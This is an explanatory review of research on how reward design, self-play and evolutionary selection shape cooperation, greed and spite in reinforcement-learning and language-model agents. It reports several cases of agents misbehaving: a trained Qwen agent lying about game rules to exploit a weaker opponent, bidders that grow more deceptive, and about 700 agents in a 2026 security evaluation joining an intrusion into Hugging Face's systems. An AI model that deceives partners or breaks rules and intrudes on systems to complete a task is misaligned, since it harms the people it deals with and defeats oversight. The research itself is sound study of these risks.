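In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) had two agents play the video game Pong, each moving a paddle to stop a ball from getting past. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. An agent always lost 1 point for missing the ball. The researchers varied its reward for an opponent's miss from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1.

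This amounts to varying λ. If an agent's own payoff is −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, an opponent's miss changes its reward by −λ. Ordinary Pong therefore has λ = −1, and at λ = 1 both agents lose a point whenever either of them misses. After training, each pair played ten games, with these averages:

| λ | Hits per rally | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
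| −0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| −0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| 0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| 1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

With λ near 1, some rallies went on indefinitely. Both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth. When λ was negative, scoring earned points, so the agents often chose to serve. When λ was zero or higher, they could only lose points by playing, so they learned not to serve, and the game resumed only when a random action launched the ball.

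Cooperation did not grow steadily with λ. At λ = 0.5 a rally still lasted about six hits, fewer than in ordinary Pong, while at 0.75 it lasted hundreds. This may be partly because play stops for about 400 frames after the opponent misses, and the agent cannot miss the ball during that pause. Tampuu and colleagues point instead to their learning algorithm, which overestimates future reward, and think that a more accurate one might produce cooperation at a smaller λ. Either way, developers cannot assume that a moderate λ will make agents somewhat cooperative.

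In Pong, an agent can score only by making its opponent miss, so competitive play there is not evidence of spite. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which harming a rival earns no direct reward. In this game, Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Reward was individual throughout. The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away.

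After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed a rival for a long time. An agent that removes its rival loses a little time but can then eat all the apples, so c is negative in the harm inequality, and attacking benefits the agent even at λ = 0.

Leibo and colleagues tested whether Gathering was a social dilemma by matching peaceful agents trained where apples were plentiful with aggressive ones trained where apples were scarce, and recording their rewards. Most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which the selfish choice gives a player a higher reward whatever the other does, although both do better if neither makes it. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never got.

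Larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In Wolfpack, a second game with individual rewards, two wolves chased one prey and earned more if both were close by when one caught it. Larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone.

Language models can now write the code for agents in games like Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a model is told to maximise reward per agent and writes a single program that every agent runs, so an agent that attacks a rival is attacking another copy of the same program. Reward per agent is the group's total reward divided by a fixed number, so maximising it is the same as maximising fully shared reward, though the instruction is easy to misread as individual reward.

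### Bargaining at three values of λ

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein), the source of the λ formula, trained GPT-3.5 separately at λ = 1, 0 and −1. In its game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can earn at most 10 points. They exchange messages, and then each submits a private claim. If the two claims do not add up exactly to the items available, both players score zero.

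In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, which produced 1,000 dialogues, one from each side of each game. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average reward, fine-tuned the model to imitate them, and repeated the process up to ten times. The average included both players' rewards from the same game, which causes the hidden competition described in the previous section, but with 1,000 rewards in the average, the effect was negligible.

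Scores rose sharply under both individual and shared reward. At λ = 1 each player receives both players' points, so the numbers in the two rows are on different scales:

| Reward | Self-play, before and after | With people, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (λ = 0) | 0.4 and 5.8 | 0.8 and 4.9 |
| Shared (λ = 1) | 0.7 and 12.1 | 4.6 and 11.6 |

Most of the gain came from completing more games. Before training, only 6.8% of self-play games ended in a valid agreement. Afterwards, 96.4% did at λ = 0 and 91.0% at λ = 1. The model stopped inventing items, and it contradicted itself or misstated its values less often. When Liao and colleagues counted only the games with people at λ = 0 that ended in a deal, further training was no longer associated with higher scores. When they started from a model already fine-tuned on 300 human games, self-play raised its score with people only from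 4.8 to 5.7. GPT-3.5 learned to follow the rules under both rewards, but the results provide little evidence on whether either reward made it greedier.

Training failed at λ = −1, where the two players' rewards always add up to zero. Because this makes an average self-play score uninformative, Liao and colleagues tested the model against GPT-4 instead and found no improvement. In preliminary games with people, roughly 95% ended without agreement.

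The model had learned to submit the opponent's share instead of its own, which worked in self-play because both copies did it. Suppose two players agree to split three books, two for the first and one for the second. If both are copies of the model, the first claims one and the second claims two, so the claims add up to three and the game accepts them. If the second player is a person who correctly claims one book, the model also claims one and the deal fails.

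Liao and colleagues blame sparse reward. Because few games at λ = −1 ended in agreement with a positive score, they also kept games with valid agreements that scored zero. With so few successful examples, fine-tuning could reinforce a strange strategy that happened to succeed. They conclude that this kind of self-play needs a starting model that already succeeds fairly often in the intended way.

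The failed deals are therefore not evidence of spite, and would not be even from a competent model. At λ = −1, any deal that puts one player ahead gives the other a negative reward, while failing to reach a deal gives both players zero, so the player who would end up behind should refuse.

### Individual reward and greed

Piche and colleagues trained newer open models in three games that test for greed more directly. Each game lasts ten rounds, so a player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds.

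The first game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, two players choose A or B. They earn 3 each if both choose A and 1 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose B earns 5 and the other earns 0. The prompt does not name the game, which makes it harder for a model to rely on descriptions of the game in its training data.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. An item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player claims a number of each item. If the claims exceed the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims.

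Trust-and-Split has only coins, ten per round, but adds private information. Each player is secretly dealt rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before both submit their claims. The game then reveals the hands, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it in the next round.

If both players claim all ten coins, each receives five, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other earns 100, for an average of 50. Over many rounds each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so both score more if whoever holds the losing hand claims nothing. Within a single round, however, a player with the losing hand who takes coins gains 1 point for every 10 the other loses. By the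 harm inequality, taking coins is rewarded at any λ below 0.1, and therefore under individual reward.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play with individual reward, and every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models began with more than the greedy payoff, but their payoff gradually fell to that level. In Split No-Comm, they learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including items the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

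These agents took small gains that caused their partners large losses, as an agent indifferent to its partner would. The experiment never rewarded them for giving up points to make a partner lose more.

A developer who trains a model on one game and deploys it elsewhere needs to know whether such greed carries over. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then tested it on tasks it had not trained on, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much to give another, and a questionnaire on narcissism and rivalry. The model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training. This is evidence that training on one game can shift a model's social preferences more broadly. The model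 again gave less weight to others' interests, but there was no sign that it had come to treat their losses as good in themselves.

### Shared reward and exploitable partners

Training agents on the sum of both players' rewards solved the problem when those agents played each other. In Trust-and-Split, agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned 49.9 points per round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. But they earned only 17.5 against the greedy agents, which earned 50.6.

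A smaller positive λ would not have avoided this. When λ is above 0.1, an agent with the losing hand does best in that round by giving up the coins, even to a partner who never does the same. When λ is below 0.1, the agent does best by claiming them all. A fixed weight therefore cannot by itself make the agent generous to a cooperative partner and firm with a greedy one. The agent would have to learn that from the history of the game.

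The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that removing spite could weaken well-aligned AI systems in bargaining. If others see these systems as less spiteful, misaligned competitors may offer them worse deals, because a system that will never accept a loss to punish someone can make fewer credible threats.

### Advantage Alignment

To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that Duque and colleagues designed for small networks. Ordinary training multiplies each update by the agent's own advantage, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces it with

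C₁(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

A₁(t) is the agent's advantage in round t, and A₂(t) is the other player's. The bracketed term is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with less weight on older ones. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast that weight falls, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

The whole factor that multiplies A₂(t) works like a λ that changes with the history of the game. Suppose that β = 1, γ = 0.9 and only the previous round counts. If the agent's advantage in that round was +1, the factor is +0.81 and training reinforces actions that help the other player; if it was −1, the factor is −0.81 and training reinforces actions that hurt the other player. An agent that does well when its partner cooperates and badly when its partner is greedy therefore learns to reciprocate both behaviors.

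The formula requires both players' rewards, but only during training. The finished model, like any other language model, responds just to the information available to it in the game.

Piche and colleagues also saved earlier versions of the agent. In half of the training games, the agent played against one of these instead of its current version. This kept it from adapting only to its latest self.

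They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way with eight random seeds, which are separate runs with different random choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors. They lost a little in the first round, before they had seen what the opponent would do. The results in Trust-and-Split show the trade-off most clearly:

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's points per round | Opponent's points per round |
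|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Individual reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Individual reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy opponent, the Advantage Alignment agents earned nearly as much as a greedy agent would. They earned less with each other than the summed-reward agents did. They also took some advantage of partners that always cooperated, which reciprocity doesn't rule out. The same happened in Split No-Comm, where they averaged 134 points and such a partner averaged 102.7.

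Piche and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Every run became greedy without the extra term, even when the older opponents were kept. When only the older opponents were removed, the agents became greedy in Split No-Comm but did as well as with the full method in Trust-and-Split. Telling an untrained model to cooperate first and then copy its partner's last move produced similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

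The method is not yet dependable. In the two splitting games, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, which lowers the averages in the table. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down, and the model produced malformed text. They also tested only two-player games.

The strength β must also be chosen carefully. If it is too large, the extra term can outweigh the agent's own advantage. Piche and colleagues found that agents could then increase the term by doing badly themselves, because if the agent's past advantages and the other player's current advantage are both negative, their product is positive. A method meant to teach cooperation can then reward an agent for a run of losses followed by harm to its partner, which comes close to rewarding spite. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away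 from greedy play.

### Learning against a fixed opponent

Self-play does not show how a greedy agent would treat a partner that cannot adapt. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen agent on individual reward in Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to exploit its partner, and the gap between their rewards widened. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. The same pattern appeared after about 150 steps in a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort.

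The agent sometimes won coins by misstating the rules. When it had scissors and its opponent had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such offers. In the conversations Piche and colleagues examined, the model reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it.

Agents trained on the same individual reward told the truth about their hands in self-play but lied to GPT-OSS-120B. Only the opponent differed, and the agents probably lied because it could change what GPT-OSS-120B did. It would claim fewer coins if it believed its hand had lost, which left more for the agent. In self-play, two greedy copies claim every coin whatever they hear, so lying gains nothing.

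A new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate in runs across eight random seeds, because the fixed agent retaliated against greedy play. An agent's training opponents can therefore influence what it learns as much as its own reward does.

### The case for opposed rewards

Strictly opposed rewards can produce useful training, despite the failure at λ = −1 in the bargaining game. *SPIRAL* trained models by self-play on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a tiny version of poker), and a simple negotiation game. Although the training included no mathematics problems, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of the larger Qwen3-8B-Base from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models with more prior training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a DeepSeek model already trained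 for reasoning rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. For all five models tested, self-play beat fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

The *SPIRAL* researchers looked for habits that had spread from the games to mathematics. Case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72% of the game records they examined from late in training and in 71% of the mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values spread less, appearing in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions.

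A central advantage of self-play is that the opponent keeps improving. An agent trained against a fixed Gemini model won none of its games early on and 62.5% after 384 steps, but its reasoning gains levelled off once it learned to exploit that opponent. Throughout self-play, the agent won only slightly more than half of its games against recent copies of itself, so it always had more to learn.

These comparisons show the value of an improving opponent, but they don't isolate the value of opposed rewards. *SPIRAL* did not train the same models on cooperative games with a partner that improves alongside them, and it lists cooperative games as future work. The bargaining experiment suggests that such training is worth testing, since self-play in that experiment helped at λ = 0 and λ = 1 and failed only at λ = −1.

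*SPIRAL*'s main results also include no measure of cooperation, spite or honesty. In Truth and Deception, a game outside the training set, the Qwen3-4B model trained on all three training games won 84.0% of its games against a Gemini model, up from 49.6% for the base model. These win rates measure skill at the game and don't show how the model would behave when deception is unwelcome.

Even a careful test might not have found a clear change in motives. In a zero-sum game, an agent that values its own score plays the same way as one that values its opponent's loss, so training on such games alone doesn't favor either motive. The motive a model acquires would depend on what it had learned before and on which motive is simpler for the network to represent.

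### Separating greed from spite

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) examines how language models compete without training them under different rewards. When the prompt gave the models several rounds and made clear that the game was not zero-sum, they tended to maximise the players' total payoff rather than settle at the Nash equilibrium that selfish players would reach. This fits the finding of Piche and colleagues that models are more cooperative before training on individual reward than after it.

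*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models play similarly in competitive games but vary 48-fold in cooperation. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. The paper attributes this to how companies train their models. But companies differ in data, human feedback and reward design at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one reward structure.

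Prompts can also create competition. *The Hunger Game Debate* found that judges who focused on the task reduced harmful competition between debating models, while biased incentives made it worse. *neuralFOMO* (2025) tests for something closer to spite. A model chooses among four ways of dividing points between itself and a peer, is told whether it is ahead or behind, and then chooses again. In one version, the options that give the model the most points also leave the smallest gap between the two, so it can get a bigger lead only by accepting fewer points. Some of the eight models tested made envious choices in some situations. Neither experiment trained the models on relative reward.

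In the training experiments described here, only Liao and colleagues trained the same language model under both absolute and strictly opposed reward. Their training at λ = −1 broke down, so the experiment cannot show how a model that had successfully learned under relative reward would behave in other settings.

Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would help only if selfish and spiteful agents played the game differently. In the prisoner's dilemma and Trust-and-Split, they make the same choices in any single round, because the greedy move both raises the agent's own score and lowers its partner's. If Piche and colleagues had rewarded agents for the difference in scores, the results could have looked the same as those from individual reward.

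In the two-action game from Duersch and colleagues in the previous section, selfish players choose A and players rewarded for the difference choose B, so that game would separate the two. Gathering with plentiful apples would also work. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples grew back faster than an agent could collect them, even agents that gave great weight to future reward did not learn to attack, since removing a rival gained them nothing. An agent rewarded for the difference in scores would still have a reason to attack there, because a rival collects no apples while it is out of the game. Training one group of agents on individual reward and an otherwise identical group on the difference in scores in that setting, then switching both to individual reward, would show whether any of the aggression persists after the incentive for it is removed.

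## Selecting agents across generations and tournaments

A developer can also improve agents by running a population of them, copying those that do well and discarding the rest. As the calculations above showed, this can favour agents that harm others even when each agent's score is its own payoff, because in a small population an agent can improve its rank by lowering the others' scores. The strength of that incentive depends on which agents play each other and which ones the developer compares.

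### Prizes for rank

Tournaments are a familiar form of such selection. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two well-known tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They drew attention to tit for tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a flaw in contests of this kind. In his example, players occasionally get a chance to make their opponent lose 100 points without losing any themselves. The opponent cannot detect this and so cannot punish it. A player rewarded in proportion to its own points gains nothing from doing this, but a player competing for rank should always do it, since the loss may drop the opponent below it in the standings. It should even give up a small part of its own score for the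 chance.

Oesterheld guesses that the incentive to hurt rivals matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt a rival without losing many points, and matters more in complex games. Adding entrants weakens the incentive, as in the earlier calculations. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

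Rank prizes also encourage risk-taking. If only the top places earn prizes, an entrant may prefer a strategy that wins one time in ten and otherwise finishes last to one that reliably scores well but never wins. For the same reason, entrants in forecasting contests can improve their chances of winning by reporting forecasts they don't believe.

Paying entrants in proportion to their points would avoid both problems, but Oesterheld considers it impractical. It would pay people merely for entering, and charging a fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Much of the reward is also prestige, which organisers cannot hand out in proportion to points. A developer who copies programs within a population of fixed size has a different difficulty, because each copy must replace another agent, which makes some comparison between agents unavoidable.

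### Playing across groups and ranking within them

The remedy that Oesterheld proposes is to make sure that no entrant competes for rank with anyone it plays:

1. Divide the entrants at random into group A and group B.
2. Have every entrant in A play every entrant in B, with no games inside either group.
3. Rank the members of A against each other by the points they earned, and rank the members of B in the same way.

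Suppose four entrants each earn 50 points per game, but one can secretly lower each opponent's score by 30 points without losing any itself. If everyone plays everyone, the harmful entrant finishes with 150 points and the other three with 120. Now suppose the organiser splits the four into pairs, has each entrant play only the members of the other pair, and ranks entrants within their own pair. The harmful entrant and its partner each earn 100 points, while their opponents finish with 70. The harmful entrant gains no advantage because its victims are ranked separately, and if harming them lost it even one point, it would rank below its partner.

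The same arrangement works for a developer who copies agents instead of awarding prizes, provided that winners replace losers from their own group. In a single pool, an agent can make up for the points it sacrifices by causing its opponent a large enough loss, but splitting the pool makes this impossible.

The split doesn't remove every reason to harm an opponent. An agent still benefits from harm that earns it points, and from a visible willingness to fight if that makes opponents give way. Copies of one agent could also exploit the split if they sit in both groups and can recognise each other. They could spare each other and harm everyone else, which would help their copies in the other group win places. Hiding the agents' identities would make this harder.

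Splitting the pool also makes the results less informative. With 40 entrants, each one faces 39 opponents in an ordinary tournament. Oesterheld says this falls to 19 after the split, though with two equal groups each entrant would face the 20 members of the other group. If opponents vary independently, the error in an entrant's average score grows by about 40%. Rerunning the tournament with new splits and adding up the scores would not safely recover the lost precision, because entrants who play each other in one round would also be competing on their final totals.

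Outsiders can undo the remedy as well. If the organiser publishes the programs, anyone can play them all against each other and announce a combined ranking. Even if only the scores are public, an observer may declare the higher of the two winning scores the real champion. That comparison is unfair in a small contest because the two winners faced different opponents, but it becomes more accurate as the groups grow. Once either ranking carries prestige, contestants again benefit from harming their opponents.

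Oesterheld considers publishing each score only as a distance from the top of its group. This would keep a casual observer from comparing scores across groups, but if both groups contain nearly identical programs, such as one that always defects, a careful observer could use them to line up the two scales. Publishing only ranks appears to prevent this, but readers then can't tell whether the runner-up nearly won, which makes a close second place worth less and gambling more attractive. A developer selecting agents privately faces the equivalent risk if a later stage compares the two groups' winners on their old scores.

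### Evolving the reward itself

Splitting the pool removes a reason to harm others without adding a reason to help them. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tested ways of selecting for cooperation in two five-player video games.

In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in a distant body of water. Cleaning the water takes a player away from the apples and earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more are left nearby, so a group that picks everything at once ruins its supply. In both games a player can tag another, in which case the tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

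The researchers kept a population of 50 agents. Reinforcement learning trained each agent's policy, while evolution more slowly changed its reward network. This tiny neural network took all five players' recent rewards as input and added a bonus or penalty to the agent's own reward. It worked like an adjustable λ, so selection could produce agents that were rewarded or penalized for the others' success.

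Wang and colleagues compared several ways of matching and selecting agents. In the simplest, each agent had its own reward network, played with randomly chosen agents, and was selected by its own score. In another, the researchers ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped similar ones together. In a third, all five players in a game shared a reward network but had different policies. The researchers selected policies by individual score and reward networks by the group's total.

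| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total score near 0 | Total score near 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | No improvement | No improvement |
| Individual | Random | No improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

In Harvest, a group collects 400 points when everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Individual selection with random matching improved little on this because when an agent cleans or holds back, only that agent gives up reward, while the benefit goes mostly to agents competing with it for survival. Grouping agents by cooperativeness directs that benefit to other cooperators, but it had no effect without a reward network.

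Shared reward networks did about as well as matching agents by cooperativeness, or as an earlier hand-designed reward meant to discourage inequality, and they didn't require a measure of cooperativeness. In Harvest, Wang and colleagues counted an agent as cooperative if it scored below the group's average, so an agent could also count as cooperative because others had often tagged it.

In Harvest, players tagged each other more with individual reward networks than with shared networks that used recent rewards. One tag takes 1 point from the tagger and lowers the average of the other 49 agents by 50/49, or about 1.02 points. The harm inequality therefore suggests that selecting agents by their score relative to that average would slightly favour tagging, although reinforcement learning on an agent's own score would discourage it. The experiment did not isolate this effect.

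Reward networks did worse and were less stable when they used the rewards players expected to receive instead of those they had recently received. The two games also produced different networks. In Cleanup it was enough for agents to value other players' rewards, while Harvest seemed to need a more complex rule, perhaps to discourage overpicking. All the networks had accurate information about every player's reward, which agents from different companies would rarely have.

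### Generations of language models

A developer can evolve a language model's written strategies or prompts while keeping its weights fixed. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since superseded.

Twelve copies of one model played a donor game. In each round, one agent could give some of its resources to another, which received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so a donor could not expect to be repaid by the recipient, but donors saw how the recipient had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process ran for ten generations.

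Only the Claude populations improved on average. GPT-4o's donations declined, and several Gemini runs improved before cooperation collapsed. Two of the five Claude runs also failed. Agents in those runs gave an average of 44% and 47% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold.

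In a second version, donors could spend resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's resources. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters, and their average wealth rose. Gemini agents did it in 14.29% and became much poorer. Under the survival rule, agents had little reason to punish others to improve their rank. In a population of 12, spending 1 unit to destroy 2 lowers the average of the other 11 by only 2/11 of a unit, so it helps only an agent competing closely with its target for the last surviving place.

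New agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment did not copy the survivors exactly. Claude's were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Cooperation could therefore have risen or fallen even without selection, because of how each model rewrites a strategy. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and many generational studies have the same weakness.

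Newer studies have had mixed results. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a method in which models are told to take an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude when writing strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used the same method with four newer models, two from Google and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI. The simulation copied better-scoring agents in a population of 12 until only one attitude remained.

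When the three attitudes started with equal numbers of agents, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents, which also mostly cooperated, won most often in the other two. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were flipped at random, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, but only three combinations exceeded the 67% expected by chance. Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies in all four models.

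Which company made a model was a better predictor of the outcome than the model's generation. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in tournaments where the models chose every move themselves, with Gemini more aggressive and OpenAI's models more cooperative.

The results are much worse in large groups. Willis and colleagues' simulation of imitation, introduced in the opening section, included 512 users and three social dilemmas. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best). When agents played in groups of four, welfare settled between 57% and 91%, depending on the game. In groups of 64, it settled between 4% and 23%.

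Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some of them consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them. Retaliation may also explain part of the contrast with the prisoner's dilemma results. In a two-player game, an agent can retaliate directly against a defector. In Willis and colleagues' games, an agent saw only how many players had cooperated in the last round, so it could not withhold cooperation from a defector without withholding it from everyone.

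### Side effects of selection

Selection can also change behaviour that no one is scoring. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each question. Agents that ran out of money disappeared, and new agents with rewritten copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced them. The agents received neither the payment rule nor any feedback.

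Each answer earned 100 units, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. Accuracy in that market rose from 37% to 94%. The other market had no fines but charged 1 unit for each token (a small chunk of text) that an agent wrote. Agents initially averaged about 309 tokens, and an agent writing that much lost about 209 units a round and ran through its starting balance of 1,000 units in the fifth round. Prompts in this market came to include phrases such as "Silence is mandatory", average length fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 10%.

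Accuracy fell in the second market even though nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The model calculates better when it writes out its working, so selecting against long answers also selected against correct ones. A developer who selects agents for their scores in a competitive game could similarly change how honest or aggressive they are without scoring either trait. This experiment did not test that possibility, because its agents never interacted.

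Pilgrim and colleagues also ran the control that the donor game lacked. They removed agents at random and copied random survivors, so only prompt rewriting could move the population in a consistent direction. Average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs the change was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that a developer should run such a control before attributing a population's good or bad behaviour to selection.

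Agents can also revise their own strategies without being copied or discarded. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language models bid for contracts, reviewed the session and rewrote their instructions. The models became more deceptive, and the paper calls deception evolutionarily stable. But each agent revised its strategy only once, and no population of strategies competed to survive, so the experiment does not show whether honest bidders could invade a population of deceptive ones.

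### When every copy faces the same test

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a form of selection in which agents do not affect one another. It considers a lineage, a population of copies that share one policy. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between completing a task and respecting a rule of conduct. Only one option then earns a reward, and it is the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose it leaves m copies, and the rest leave none.

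Suppose completing the task earns the reward in 80% of generations and respecting the rule earns it in the other 20%. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, which is the best any single copy can do. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out the first time respecting the rule earns the reward, after five generations on average.

A lineage survives by dividing its copies between the two actions. If a share f completes the task, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when the task earns the reward and m(1 − f) when conduct does. Its average logarithmic growth per generation is

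log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

A small increase in f adds 0.8/f to this growth rate for each unit of increase and takes away 0.2/(1 − f). The two balance at f = 0.8, so the fastest-growing lineage matches the frequency of the rewards. The next table takes m = 2 and follows 1,000 copies through ten generations, eight of which reward the task and two of which reward conduct:

| Share completing the task | Copies after ten generations |
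|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 80% | 6,872 |
| 95% | 1,698 |
| 100% | 0 |

An individual copy in the matching lineage succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Matching lowers each copy's success rate but ensures that the lineage's copies are never all on the wrong side at once, much as an investor's strategy might lower expected returns but prevent ruin.

The advantage depends on the shared risk. If each copy faced an independent draw, about 80% of task-completing copies would succeed in every generation, and always completing the task would be best for the lineage too. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if the draw is shared in half of all generations, it is best for 88% of copies to complete the task. A developer who grades all agents in a generation on the same few test cases can therefore favour a different mixture of behaviour from one who grades each agent on its own random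 sample.

In a sandbox, a test environment where an automatic scorer checks only whether the task is complete, a lineage gains nothing from variation among its copies. Completing the task always earns the reward, so each copy that respects the rule instead slows the lineage's growth. Selection favours a lineage whose copies always complete the task, but that lineage dies out the first time real users reward conduct rather than completion. Doing well in the sandbox is therefore no evidence that an agent will behave well outside it.

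Brennan and colleagues relate this to an OpenAI security evaluation in the summer of 2026. About 1,200 agents received tasks with one measure of success, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems. The incident fits the behaviour a task-only sandbox would favour, but the researchers acknowledge that the incident does not establish how the agents acquired that behaviour.

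### How long earlier learning lasts

Developers often train a model on conduct and later train it further on tasks alone. To study the effect, Brennan and colleagues give the lineage a simple way to learn. In each kind of situation, it counts how often each action has earned the reward and divides its copies accordingly, starting from one imaginary observation of each. After 100 cases that rewarded only conduct, followed by n sandbox cases that rewarded only the task, the share of copies that break the rule is

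(1 + n) / (102 + n).

This starts at about 1% and reaches 50% at n = 100, so reversing the lineage's usual behaviour takes as many sandbox cases as the lineage had conduct cases.

Violations appear much sooner than reversal. If an evaluator checks one randomly selected copy each time, a first violation is more likely than not within 12 sandbox cases. After 1,000 conduct cases, reversal takes 1,000 sandbox cases, but a first violation is likely within 37. Ten times as much conduct training therefore delays the first violation only by a factor of about three. Checking more copies reveals a violation even earlier, so a company that runs thousands of copies should expect to see violations long before the typical copy has changed.

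This resistance comes from remembering every case. A learner that moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome gradually forgets the old ones, so seven sandbox cases reverse its behaviour however much it had learned about conduct before. A built-in prohibition would withstand any number of sandbox cases, but it couldn't adapt if the designer had misjudged what people want. In the model, users who sometimes reward the forbidden action would eliminate a lineage with such a prohibition.

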